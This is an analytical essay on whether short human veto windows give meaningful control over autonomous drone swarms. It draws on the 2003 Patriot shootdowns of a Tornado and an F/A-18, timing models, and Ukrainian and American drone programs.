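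But Hawley wrote that, as of 2017, the Army hadn't lengthened training substantially and still moved soldiers out of Patriot crews before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He thinks safe use requires crews who learn from experience when to distrust the system, hands-on training with hard cases, and developers who can still change the design after seeing people use it. The problem looks fixable, but fixing it would take more time and people, and automation often appeals to armies because they expect it to save both.

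### What follows for swarms

If the strong version is right and no short veto amounts to control, a swarm would be a worse case than Patriot. The Army could print the rules by which Patriot's software identified aircraft, but an operator has no such list for software that learned to recognize trucks from images. Because the drones share information, a second drone's matching identification may only repeat the first one's mistake. General Vane's complaint would also apply to a swarm, since the operator faces a sudden countdown after a long search.

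On this view a state would have two honest choices. It could have a person select or approve each target, with enough time and some information that didn't come from the swarm. Or it could admit that humans are effectively out of the loop and defend the swarm, if it can, by limits like the ICRC's. The countdown would not help justify the swarm in either case. Bode urges governments to specify the human's purpose, which might include correcting errors, keeping someone accountable or acting as a fail-safe. A ten-second veto might serve as a fail-safe in an obvious emergency, but it would be a poor way to correct errors. By the same reasoning, Phalanx would have to be justified by necessity and the gun's reliability, with the sailor's button as a fail-safe.

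The weaker version is only that crews have often lacked the time, knowledge and training to supervise, so decades of use don't show that a short veto works. This version fits the evidence better because outsiders know little about ordinary operations. It would let Phalanx crews keep their automatic mode and would allow a veto on swarm strikes if its proponents could show that it works. A military could test one by mixing false targets into realistic trials and counting how many of the strikes on them its operators stopped in time, while supervising as many simultaneous strikes as they would in combat. The time needed might depend on the target and its surroundings, from ten seconds or less for a radar on an empty hill to more than two minutes for a truck on a busy road.

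## Who sets the time limit in a drone swarm strike

An attacker who claims, like the ship's crew, that there was no more time has to show that something other than its own choices set the limit. The length of the countdown doesn't show this, because the attacker's choices and outside events both affect how much time the operator has at every step of a strike.

### From search to last abort

The table follows one supervised strike in general terms and assumes that the operator has a veto. Under a consent rule the steps are the same, but the drones don't attack until someone approves.

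| Step | What happens | What the attacker chooses | What the attacker can't choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Drones look for targets in an area | The area, the kinds of target, the number of drones and how long they stay | Battery life, weather, enemy fire |
| Classification | Software matches an object to a type of target | How certain the software has to be, and whether a second drone must take a look | Smoke, a bad angle, a civilian truck that resembles a military one |
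| Announcement | The operator gets an alert that the drones will strike | How early the alert goes out and what it shows | Jamming that delays or blocks the alert |
| Countdown | The operator can object | How long it lasts, how many run at once, and whether silence means fire or hold | A target that moves off or opens fire |
| Commitment | A drone begins its attack run or releases a weapon | Whether the drone looks again before it begins | A battery close to empty |
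| Last abort | The operator's final chance to stop the strike passes | Whether the weapon can break off, and whether the operator stays connected | A link that fails during the attack run |

The veto window runs from the announcement to the last abort, so it can be longer than the countdown.

The timing of the alert, which is a software setting, matters as much as the countdown. Suppose the software recognizes a truck from 2 kilometers away and the drone flies at 20 meters per second. That is about the speed that Scaleout, a Swedish AI company, gave for a test drone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. The drone reaches the truck in 100 seconds. If the software alerts the operator as soon as it recognizes the truck, the operator can use nearly all of that time without delaying the strike. If the alert goes out 300 meters from the truck,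 the operator has 15 seconds.

Early alerts send the operator more false alarms, because software is usually less certain about distant objects. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that in tests Ukraine's defense ministry ran in September 2026, drones had to lock on to a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters. At 20 meters per second, a drone covers 500 meters in 25 seconds. If software can't recognize a target reliably from much farther away, an operator who needs a full minute will get it only if the drone delays its attack.

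Someone also has to decide what a drone does if its operator doesn't respond. In a Swedish demonstration in 2026, a drone running Scaleout's software searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most important target it had found, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Once someone had pressed the start button, human input was optional. A pilot stood by as a failsafe, and the drone would attack unless the pilot intervened. The mission took under 320 seconds, leaving up to two minutes after the search ended. A pilot alerted at that point could have used much of that time to check the target without slowing the drone down. But this was a single drone on a test range. The mission also didn't depend on a communications link, and a pilot would need one to step in.

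The attacker also decides how many strikes to put up for review at once. If each review takes 20 seconds and each window lasts 60, one person can review three strikes that start together. If ten start together and the drones fire unless someone vetoes the strike, seven go ahead without review. The attacker could instead stagger the alerts, which would take 200 seconds for all ten, or add operators. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, an analysis from the think tank RUSI, contrasts a 2007 study, which predicted that one person could never reliably control more than five vehicles, with the 100 drones that are possible today. That progress is in controlling vehicles, and one person would still need more than half an hour to review 100 strikes at 20 seconds each.

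Ukraine has a related problem with Avengers, an AI system that finds targets in video from drones and other cameras. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week and that people validate the targets. At that rate, there is one target to validate about every 50 seconds, day and night, though many analysts presumably share the work. The article recommends capping the number of priority alerts each person receives and treating near-100-percent approval under heavy load as a warning sign. Swarm designers could also cap alerts and check how often operators object.

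How late an operator can abort a strike depends on the weapon. A drone that crashes into its target can in principle turn away until shortly before impact, if the link holds. With a drone that drops bombs, the operator can abort the attack only until it releases them. In August 2026 Cummings Aerospace, an American manufacturer, had one operator supervise two of its Hellhound S3 attack drones from a handheld console. The operator could change or abort either mission in flight, according to UA.News' *Cummings Aerospace controls two Hellhound S3 drones from one system*. The drones carried inert payloads, flew separate routes and didn't coordinate.

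After a strike, an investigator would need records to work out how much time the operator really had. In the Lieber Institute article, Oktenli calls for tamper-evident records that include the timing of each step, the probability the software attached to its answer and whether that answer fluctuated. He adds that records can look orderly even when an enemy has fed the swarm false information. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), drones with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video.

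### What waiting costs

An attacker who gives the operator more time may lose the target. A simple model gives a sense of how much. Suppose targets leave at random, at a constant rate, after an average time T. The chance that a target is still there after a wait of w is e^(−w/T), so the share of targets lost is:

Share lost = 1 − e^(−w/T)

| Wait | Targets stay 1 hour on average | Targets stay 10 minutes on average | Targets stay 1 minute on average |
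|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.3% | 1.7% | 15% |
| 60 seconds | 1.7% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 5 minutes | 8% | 39% | 99% |

When the wait grows from 10 seconds to 60, the attacker loses about 8 more targets in every 100 if targets stay for ten minutes on average, and about 48 more if they stay for one minute.

The formula also gives the longest wait for a given loss of targets. An attacker willing to lose 5 percent of targets can wait for about a twentieth of T, which is three minutes for targets that stay an hour, 30 seconds for targets that stay ten minutes and 3 seconds for targets that stay one minute. A single time limit for every swarm strike therefore makes little sense. Ten seconds is needlessly short for a vehicle parked for the night, but long enough for the attacker to lose some vehicles that have only paused at a junction.

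The model probably overstates how much a veto weakens a strike. It counts the whole wait as delay, but an operator can review a target while the drone is flying toward it. If the flight takes 60 seconds and the operator gets the alert at the start, a 60-second window adds no delay. The model also treats a target that leaves as lost, but drones may be able to follow a truck and announce the strike again, though traffic could make that harder. Some of the vehicles that drive away will also be ones the software misidentified, which the attacker is better off not hitting.

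Random departure is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that every truck stops for exactly 20 minutes and the drones find it at a random point during the stop. The average time remaining is still 10 minutes, as in the middle column, but a five-minute wait loses 25 percent of the targets instead of 39 percent.

Other omissions make waiting look too cheap. The drones themselves can run out of power or come under fire. If enemy fire or empty batteries remove drones at random after an average time S, the two risks add up:

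Share lost = 1 − e^(−w(1/T + 1/S))

With T at 10 minutes and S at 5, a 60-second wait means losing 26 percent of the strikes instead of 9.5 percent. T may also shrink, because drivers who learn how long the drones wait will make shorter stops.

The model gives every target the same value, so losing a supply truck counts as much as losing a launcher that goes on to fire at a town. It also leaves out the wrongful strikes that a longer wait prevents, which are the reason for waiting. Armies don't publish figures for T, and a commander who wants a short window has an incentive to guess low, so anyone reviewing the choice should ask where the number came from.

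### A test for an imposed limit

In the model, a ten-second window is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The argument from necessity is stricter, because it excuses a short window only if the attacker had no reasonable alternative. A practical test is whether the time limit would remain if the attacker had announced the strike earlier, sent fewer drones or held off.

"Held off" has to mean waiting a little or coming back later. If it included not attacking at all, no time limit would count as imposed, because an army can always avoid a deadline that way. "Fewer drones" should include fewer drones per operator, because adding a second operator affects review time about as much as halving the swarm.

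#### A parked vehicle

In a drone swarm strike, the attacker nearly always chooses the time limit. The drones could alert the human operator when they first recognize a target, such as a truck, or wait for an answer before striking. The truck might leave in the meantime, but that would be an ordinary missed opportunity.

A dying battery seems to be a better reason for a time limit, but swarming weakens it. Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, makes software that coordinates small groups of attack drones. Its chief executive told reporters that a group can adapt when one drone's battery runs down, according to Ukrainian News. If that works as claimed, another drone can keep watching the truck while the operator decides. A larger group should therefore make it easier to give the operator time, provided that its drones don't all start countdowns at once.

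#### A missile launcher about to fire

If the drones find a launcher already preparing to fire, the enemy sets the time limit. Waiting may mean that the missile hits someone, and sending fewer drones wouldn't give the attacker more time. This is the offensive case closest to the ship's gun. But if the drones had been watching the launcher for ten minutes and the software alerted the operator only when the crew began preparing to fire, the attacker could have gained most of those ten minutes by asking for a decision earlier.

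The hard part is knowing whether the launcher is about to fire, since its crew may be training or doing repairs. An operator with a few seconds can't easily check, and if the software decides which targets are urgent, its errors about urgency also leave less time to catch other mistakes. A commander could reduce the problem by examining the type of launcher and the area before the drones take off. Azerbaijan did something similar in 2020 in the zones where drones could strike with no human in the loop. Bolen writes that satellites, reconnaissance drones and small clandestine teams identified targets in those zones, so people may have done more of the selecting than "no human in the loop" suggests.

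#### A lost link

Jamming can take away the operator's veto. Designers can program the drone to respond by breaking off, continuing toward a target that a person has already chosen, or looking for its own target. If it breaks off, the attacker loses the strike and perhaps the drone.

Russia and Ukraine now routinely use drones that finish an attack under software control. An operator picks the target, and the software guides the drone through the final seconds even if jamming cuts the link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. The operator has already approved the strike but loses the last chance to abort it.

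In an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, Russian operators launched about six small drones toward a petrol station 14 kilometers from the front, Hindustan Times reports, citing a New York Times investigation. The drones had cameras but no antennas for a radio link to an operator. One drone's software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognize. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

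The evidence comes largely from Ukrainian officials, but it is unusually good because investigators could read the terrain images and targeting code on the drones' unencrypted computers. It doesn't show that a veto would have saved the three people. They died because the drone missed, and an operator who approved the propane tanks as a target might have let the strike go ahead.

Russian designers, though, chose to build the drones without a veto. They could say that jamming forced this choice on them, and a drone that doesn't transmit is also harder to detect. But a petrol station doesn't move, so the operators had time to choose a specific target before launch. Jamming doesn't always make a link impossible either. LB.ua's *Міноборони* (2026) relays a claim by Ukraine's defense ministry that its system for controlling groups of drones uses protected communications and works despite Russian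 jamming.

#### A counter-drone swarm

When drones intercept other drones, the enemy decides when the incoming drones arrive and how many there are. Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor, is designed to find and destroy Russian drones without a human approving each intercept. The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass attack, requiring approval for every intercept could lead to more civilian and military deaths than supervised automatic fire. The German company Alpine Eagle has developed Sentinel, a system that sends drones against other drones, and the German military has tested it, according to an earlier article in The Cipher Brief.

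In a mass raid these interceptors pass the test, because the defender can't call off the attack. They don't necessarily pass it against a single slow drone. A Shahed, the propeller-driven, Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia uses in large numbers, flies at roughly 50 meters per second and takes more than three minutes to cover 10 kilometers. A defender who detects one at that distance probably has time to ask a person for approval. The time limit is short more because many drones arrive at once than because they fly fast, so an interceptor's software could require approval when one drone is coming but not when fifty are.

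Full automation is apparently still uncommon here. One Ukrainian product, from The Fourth Law, spots a Shahed and marks it so that a pilot knows where to fly, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. In August 2026 the company's Maksym Savanevskyi, who has a commercial interest in the technology, predicted that Ukrainian makers would field automatic interception by the end of the year.

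#### An air defense battery in ambush

If an air defense battery keeps its radar off until an enemy aircraft is close, the crew may have only seconds after switching it on to decide before the aircraft escapes or attacks. The weapon is a standard example of defense, and the crew is as short of time as any Patriot crew facing a missile. But the crew gave up time to gain surprise, so the time limit counts as mostly chosen under the test.

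The crew can answer that switching on the radar earlier would have drawn an enemy missile, which is a real constraint. If the aircraft is on its way to bomb the town that the battery protects, letting it go could also kill people, so the time limit is at least partly imposed on the crew. If the crew is only hunting for aircraft that happen to pass, a short veto window is harder to justify than it is for a drone defending a helicopter from a missile. The crew also usually has hours to find out which friendly and civilian flights to expect while it waits.

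#### Where the test is weak

The test relies on judgments that the attacker is best placed to make but has reason to slant in its own favor. Enemy defenses may stop a small group of drones but not a large one, so sending fewer isn't always a realistic alternative. Outsiders could check the attacker's claims only with records of when the software recognized the target and when the operator learned of it.

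A shortage of people is harder to classify. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's frontline units operate at 50 to 60 percent of their authorized strength, and that one brigade reportedly lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. Ukraine didn't choose that shortage, but the target of a strike doesn't cause it either. Adding operators can be good advice for the United States but useless to a Ukrainian battalion that has too few people.

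An army short of pilots can automate the flying and still leave the decision to strike to a person. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bomber drones, has targets 35 to 60 kilometers away, more than 25 minutes' flight each way. Euromaidan Press, drawing on the Ukrainian defense outlet Oboronka, reports that software plans the routes, so one pilot can handle up to five bombers and connects to each only for the few minutes it takes to aim. Most of the pilot time saved comes from the long flights, when there is nothing to approve. A countdown that halved the pilot's few minutes at the target would save little more.

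The Cipher Brief would similarly allow supervised autonomy for fast, high-volume defense and keep humans as "the real bottleneck" in slower decisions with more political or ethical weight. This division works for the parked truck and the mass raid, but it doesn't settle the launcher case, because a strike on a launcher can be both urgent and weighty.

### Who approves strikes in Ukraine

Reports of swarm warfare in Ukraine often describe attacks that are not swarms. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words in the war and says people routinely apply it to large Shahed raids. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the research organization CNA, told The Cipher Brief that the components for swarms existed but nobody had yet put them together.

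Swarmer's software is the best-known exception, and its drone groups are small. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), relaying a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report, describes a group in which one drone scouts, identifies the target and plots a route. The others are large quadcopters that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench line, and the software calculates the exact moment of release. A strike takes a crew of three instead of nine.

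A Ukrainian officer said that his unit had used the system more than 100 times, typically with three drones, while other units had launched up to eight. The Cipher Brief reports this as more than 100 uses of three to eight drones by "battlefield units", merging one unit's count with other units' group sizes. If the officer's version is right, the count covers only his unit, and the total for Ukraine could be higher.

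The Decoder writes that the operator selects the target area and authorizes an attack once the system has identified a target, after which the drones coordinate by themselves. The attack needs the operator's consent, so a veto plays no part in the normal sequence. UNITED24 Media writes that the company, Swarmer, "maintains" that a human still authorizes the final strike. The evidence for combat use is an officer's testimony to a major newspaper, while the evidence for human approval is largely what Swarmer and Ukrainian sources have told reporters. Nobody appears to have published logs or an independent check.

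Even if the account is accurate, the operator approves only the target, and the software picks the moment of release. If a few minutes pass between approval and release, the operator would also need a way to abort late, like the one the Switchblade 300's maker describes.

The Ukrainian defense ministry is also scaling up a system that lets one operator control a group of drones. The operator marks a zone on a map, and the software plans the routes and prevents collisions. The operator can switch between drones with one click and fly each by hand in the last stage. LB.ua reported in November 2026 that one battalion had doubled the cargo it delivered to the front within a month of using the system. If the ministry's figures are right, this is good evidence that one person can manage several drones under jamming, but the drones were carrying supplies, so a wrong identification would not have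 killed anyone.

Hindustan Times reports that, according to the ministry, successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold between the start of 2026 and September. The ministry also said that a human decides to use the technology. This wording could mean that a human chooses each target or only that a human switches the guidance on, the same ambiguity as in Lord Astor's answer about Phalanx. Operators ordinarily designate a target before the software takes over, which suggests that the ministry meant choosing each target.

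Ukraine's record so far therefore provides little support for a short veto window. Its reported swarms mostly require human approval to strike, the pilots of Lasar's Group connect to line up each strike, and the interceptors that attack without approval are defending against incoming drones.

### Who approves strikes in American programs

American programs were further from regular use in late 2026, and their public descriptions give more detail on control in general than on approval of strikes.

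The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is a $100 million prize program for directing drones by voice. It aims to let one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, launched the competition in January 2026. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group at the time, wanted commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. In November the Pentagon announced that the program had advanced. It plans to publish the results after the competition ends, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*.

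Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps run the Pentagon's drone reorganization, said that the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations" (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). That description fits both a system that waits for the operator's approval and one that fires unless the operator stops it. Donovan's "constraints" could include a rule that every strike needs approval, but a commander would have to state that rule.

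LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that American engineers copied from a Shahed, has already flown in combat. The Pentagon has chosen Shield AI's autonomy software, Hivemind, to let groups of LUCAS drones coordinate. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Tapped to Bring Hivemind to LUCAS Drone Program* reports that a single operator will command the swarm while humans keep control over any decision to strike. Shield AI also says the software lets drones "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention" (quoted in SOFX, 2026). The two statements are compatible if acting independently means flying, rerouting and avoiding threats, but taken literally, the second also covers attacking. Only the settings in fielded drones, or the orders to their operators, would show which reading is right.

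Shield AI planned a demonstration in the fall of 2026 with ten or more drones under one operator. The Pentagon office in charge didn't answer questions from Breaking Defense (2026) about the timetable, and no public report of the demonstration seems to have appeared by early December. LUCAS's combat record is therefore no evidence of how well one person supervises a swarm of LUCAS drones.

Another company, Auterion, has carried out a live strike on a test range in Florida. One operator defined the objectives and authorized lethal force, while the software handled navigation, formation, collision avoidance and final guidance, according to Army Recognition. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* reports that the operator engaged several targets. The account of the operator's role is largely Auterion's own. If it is accurate, the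 strike again required the operator's consent, but an operator can give a single authorization for several targets either after considering each one carefully or by pressing a button once for all of them.

According to Small Wars Journal, Western programs generally aim for more autonomy in finding and identifying targets while humans keep the lethal decisions. It cites the American program for drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, which builds legal and operational limits into the design from the start. Such limits could include a minimum review time and a cap on simultaneous strikes, but no American swarm program has announced either.

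Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on September 30, 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which may eventually set common rules. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027 and to reach an initial capability by October 1, 2027. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems and to win "the cost exchange" with the enemy. Shorter veto windows help lower costs by letting each operator oversee more drones, so the command will have a reason to shorten them even where no target imposes a deadline.

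## How well the human veto has worked in air defense

There is pressure to shorten veto windows, so it matters how often short ones have worked. Air defense should provide the best evidence, but the mistakes that operators stop seldom become public. The best-documented cases are from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

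If people are bad at supervising automation, as Hawley argues, such losses are to be expected. The details also matter because they show whether the crews lacked time or something else.

### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to an air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and the navigator. The aircraft was the second of a pair and had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, is a detailed public account.

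The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado's track appeared. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the track was heading straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The symbol was wrong because the software's criteria were very broad. Its programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending toward its base met the criteria. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

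A valid reply to the battery's IFF query would have prevented the engagement. The battery's equipment for sending encrypted queries was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery hadn't loaded them. The inquiry counted this as a cause too, though a transponder without power might not have answered either kind of query.

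The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The inquiry considered it likely that a fuller picture of the airspace would have helped the crew recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The crew's only evidence during that minute therefore came from its own radar and software, or from a silent transponder that seemed to confirm the software's conclusion. Thinking longer about the same evidence might not have changed the crew's decision. But the inquiry also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would probably have saved the two airmen even if the crew had understood the situation no better.

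The Army had taught the crew to engage early and had given it practice with generic threats rather than false alarms. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of how the Army had fitted the weapon to its soldiers, reports that operational tests had shown that the software tended to misclassify aircraft. The Army never included that information in the crews' training or procedures.

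American investigators put more weight on the aircraft than the British did. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the transponder for the misidentification and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules. The British listed the transponder as one cause, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training, and flight routes planned with too little regard for where the batteries were. Their list is more useful for judging a veto because it includes what the crew lacked as well as the aircraft's faults.

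It isn't certain that the crew that shot down the Tornado was working under a veto. The British summary says the crew "launched the missile" and had to decide whether to engage, which sounds as if the system needed their consent to fire. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and described its operating protocol as "largely automatic". *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, adds that people believed both shootdowns had happened in automatic mode. Commanders seem to have blamed automatic mode too, judging by what they did next. In either mode, the crew had a minute to decide and went along with the software. If the battery was in semi-automatic mode, they mistakenly approved the shot rather than failing to veto it.

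### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, some commanders put their launchers on standby to get a second look at targets, while the batteries stayed in automatic mode. On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, past Patriot batteries protecting an American division near Karbala.

According to Central Command's summary, as relayed in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries told their command center they had detected an incoming Iraqi missile. The center's staff believed they had to launch an interceptor quickly. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge there, the tactical director, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Two interceptors destroyed White's jet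 and killed him.

The director expected to judge the target once the launchers were ready, but by then it was too late. Central Command found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but its public summary doesn't explain how. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

Central Command concluded that the batteries had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley writes instead that electromagnetic interference with the radar had produced a false track. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight. In his account, the seeker found White's jet while searching for the nonexistent missile.

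Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, offered a similar explanation in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). He suspected that batteries stationed close together had picked up one another's radar signals and created false targets, which the software then matched with real aircraft. Because the interceptors had turned sharply to reach the jets, he also thought their homing was faulty. He was reasoning as an outsider, and neither the Army nor Raytheon, the manufacturer, would discuss the details.

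If Hawley or Postol is right, studying the track more closely wouldn't have revealed an American jet, because the track wasn't the jet's. The director needed to ask whether anything was there. Crews had reason to ask this, since Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot unit, saw operators puzzling over spurious tracks that the system had labeled as ballistic missiles, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. But when two batteries report the same missile, one report seems to confirm the other. If interference was causing false tracks on both radars, their agreement was very weak evidence of a real missile.

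A veto was still possible after the launch, since a Patriot crew can destroy its own missiles in flight. The Army's inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not doing so, finding enough evidence at the time to stop the engagement. Hawley considers that hindsight, and the timing supports him. Navy officials told White's father that the pilot radioed that he saw the two launches, and they said the interceptors reached him in less than ten seconds. If so, the director had under ten seconds to notice a launch that nobody had intended, doubt the missile report from two batteries and order the interceptors destroyed. This failed veto is the closest documented equivalent of a veto with a ten-second window.

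A longer pause before the launch might have given the false track time to disappear or another radar time to contradict it, though the public accounts don't establish how long the track lasted. It would have helped the director more if the battery had waited for an order to engage that particular track.

### What 18 percent means

Hawley's 2007 report calls Patriot's fratricide rate in the war unacceptable. Two of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18 percent, destroyed allied aircraft, though that percentage is easy to misuse.

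Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the mistake rate precisely. If each had the same chance of being a mistake, independent of the others, 2 mistakes in 11 give an exact 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 percent. Even if the two mistaken engagements had never happened, the 9 correct ones would still have been compatible with a mistake rate as high as 28 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, a military would need about 300 correct engagements in a row.

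The independence assumption doesn't hold well either. Both mistakes happened within two weeks of each other, with the same software and the same kind of training, so they provide less evidence than two independent mistakes would. The procedures also changed between them.

The 18 percent is also a share of Patriot's shots. It isn't the chance that Patriot would shoot at a friendly aircraft, which was tiny. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries destroyed roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Both figures can be right because friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at 4,000 to 1. The share depends on how many real targets there are:

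Mistaken share = wrong shots ÷ (wrong shots + correct shots)

| Enemy missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft hit | Mistaken share of shots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 9 (as in 2003) | 2 | 18% |
| 90 | 2 | 2% |

The software and the crews perform equally badly in all three rows. A swarm searching a road where nearly every vehicle is civilian would face the same problem, because even software that rarely makes mistakes would find more false targets than real ones.

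Most importantly, the 18 percent doesn't measure the veto. That would require counting the wrong engagements that operators stopped:

Catch rate = wrong engagements stopped ÷ (wrong engagements stopped + wrong engagements carried out)

Operators failed to stop 2 mistakes, and the number they did stop is unknown. The share of mistakes the veto caught would be zero if they stopped none and 90 percent if they stopped 18, which would be a respectable record.

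Riggs's account gives some reason to think that operators prevented some mistaken shootdowns. They were seeing false missile tracks, yet only two allied aircraft were hit in the whole war. Alert operators may have kept most of the false tracks from ending in a shootdown, but it may also be that launchers were on standby or that the tracks vanished before the software could act on them. Hawley mentions rumors that Patriot's automatic mode caused several close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but he doesn't say what prevented shootdowns.

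The Iraqi missiles that Patriot let pass don't count as vetoes, because none of the published reasons involves an operator who distrusted the machine. A Central Command spokesperson told Arms Control Today that batteries didn't fire at six of them because of where they would land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). The Arms Control Association later counted 14 Iraqi missiles that Patriot didn't engage. Four were out of range, one exploded soon after launch, and the other nine had no official explanation.

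### What the successful intercepts show

Patriot did its main job in 2003. The Defense Science Board found that batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed eight of the intercepts, and the board judged the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Army claimed all nine intercepts in *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). The board's more cautious count is the better one to use because it relies on other sensors and because the Army's claims for the 1991 war did not hold up under outside scrutiny.

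A veto can also go wrong when an operator stops a correct shot and the missile gets through. The nine intercepts suggest that this never happened in 2003 to a missile that threatened a defended area. Human supervision therefore did no visible harm to the defense, although it failed to save two aircraft.

It's less clear that the defense needed automatic fire. The board observed that such a protocol suits heavy missile attacks, but the defense faced nine missiles in 30 days. Bertuccelli estimated that the Al Samoud, a common Iraqi missile, took 3 to 4 minutes to reach its target. He estimated about 20 seconds to detect the launch, 10 to 60 to check the track, and another 20 to prepare the interceptor. That totals 50 to 100 seconds, so a crew facing a single missile might have had time to approve the shot.

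These are a student's rough estimates, and the interceptor's flight would use up part of the remaining time. The board also noted that the missiles' short range, and the wish to hit them high up in case they carried chemical weapons, made the crews' task harder. Still, the successes alone don't prove that the threat ruled out closer human supervision than a veto.

### Mistakes that people made themselves

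Having a person approve each shot does not always prevent mistaken shootdowns like those of 2003. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system can fire automatically, but the captain made this decision himself, during a gun battle with Iranian boats. His crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. According to the U.S. Navy's inquiry, he decided to engage the aircraft a little under four minutes after learning that it might be a threat.

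The ship's recorded radar data correctly showed the airliner climbing, as in a normal departure, but members of the crew told the captain that it was descending toward the ship. A veto on the machine wouldn't have helped, because the people who would have held it made the mistake.

More time would have helped the captain only if someone had used it to check the altitude again, or if he had accepted the risk of letting the aircraft come closer. His crew had already had minutes to read the altitude correctly, and he believed an attack was coming. If he had waited, the airliner, which was on a scheduled route, would have flown past.

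*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) summarizes what the Navy learned from its research after the shootdown. Good decisions depended on situation awareness, a correct grasp of what was happening and what would happen next. People needed deep technical and tactical knowledge to build it, however good their displays were. The Navy also concluded that it had to train Aegis crews as teams and prepare them for ambiguous situations that drills don't cover. The Army hadn't absorbed those lessons by 2003. Its inquiry criticized Patriot training for "rote drills" and judged the weapon "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

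Two days after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar after his instruments indicated that a radar was targeting him. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the pilot mistakenly fired on friendly forces because a machine indicated that he was under attack and he had little time to find out by whom.

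Human approval failed again at sea in December 2024. The crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook two F/A-18s from the carrier they were escorting for antiship missiles and fired at them, shooting one down and narrowly missing the other. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, the Navy's investigation concluded that the commanding officer's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent".

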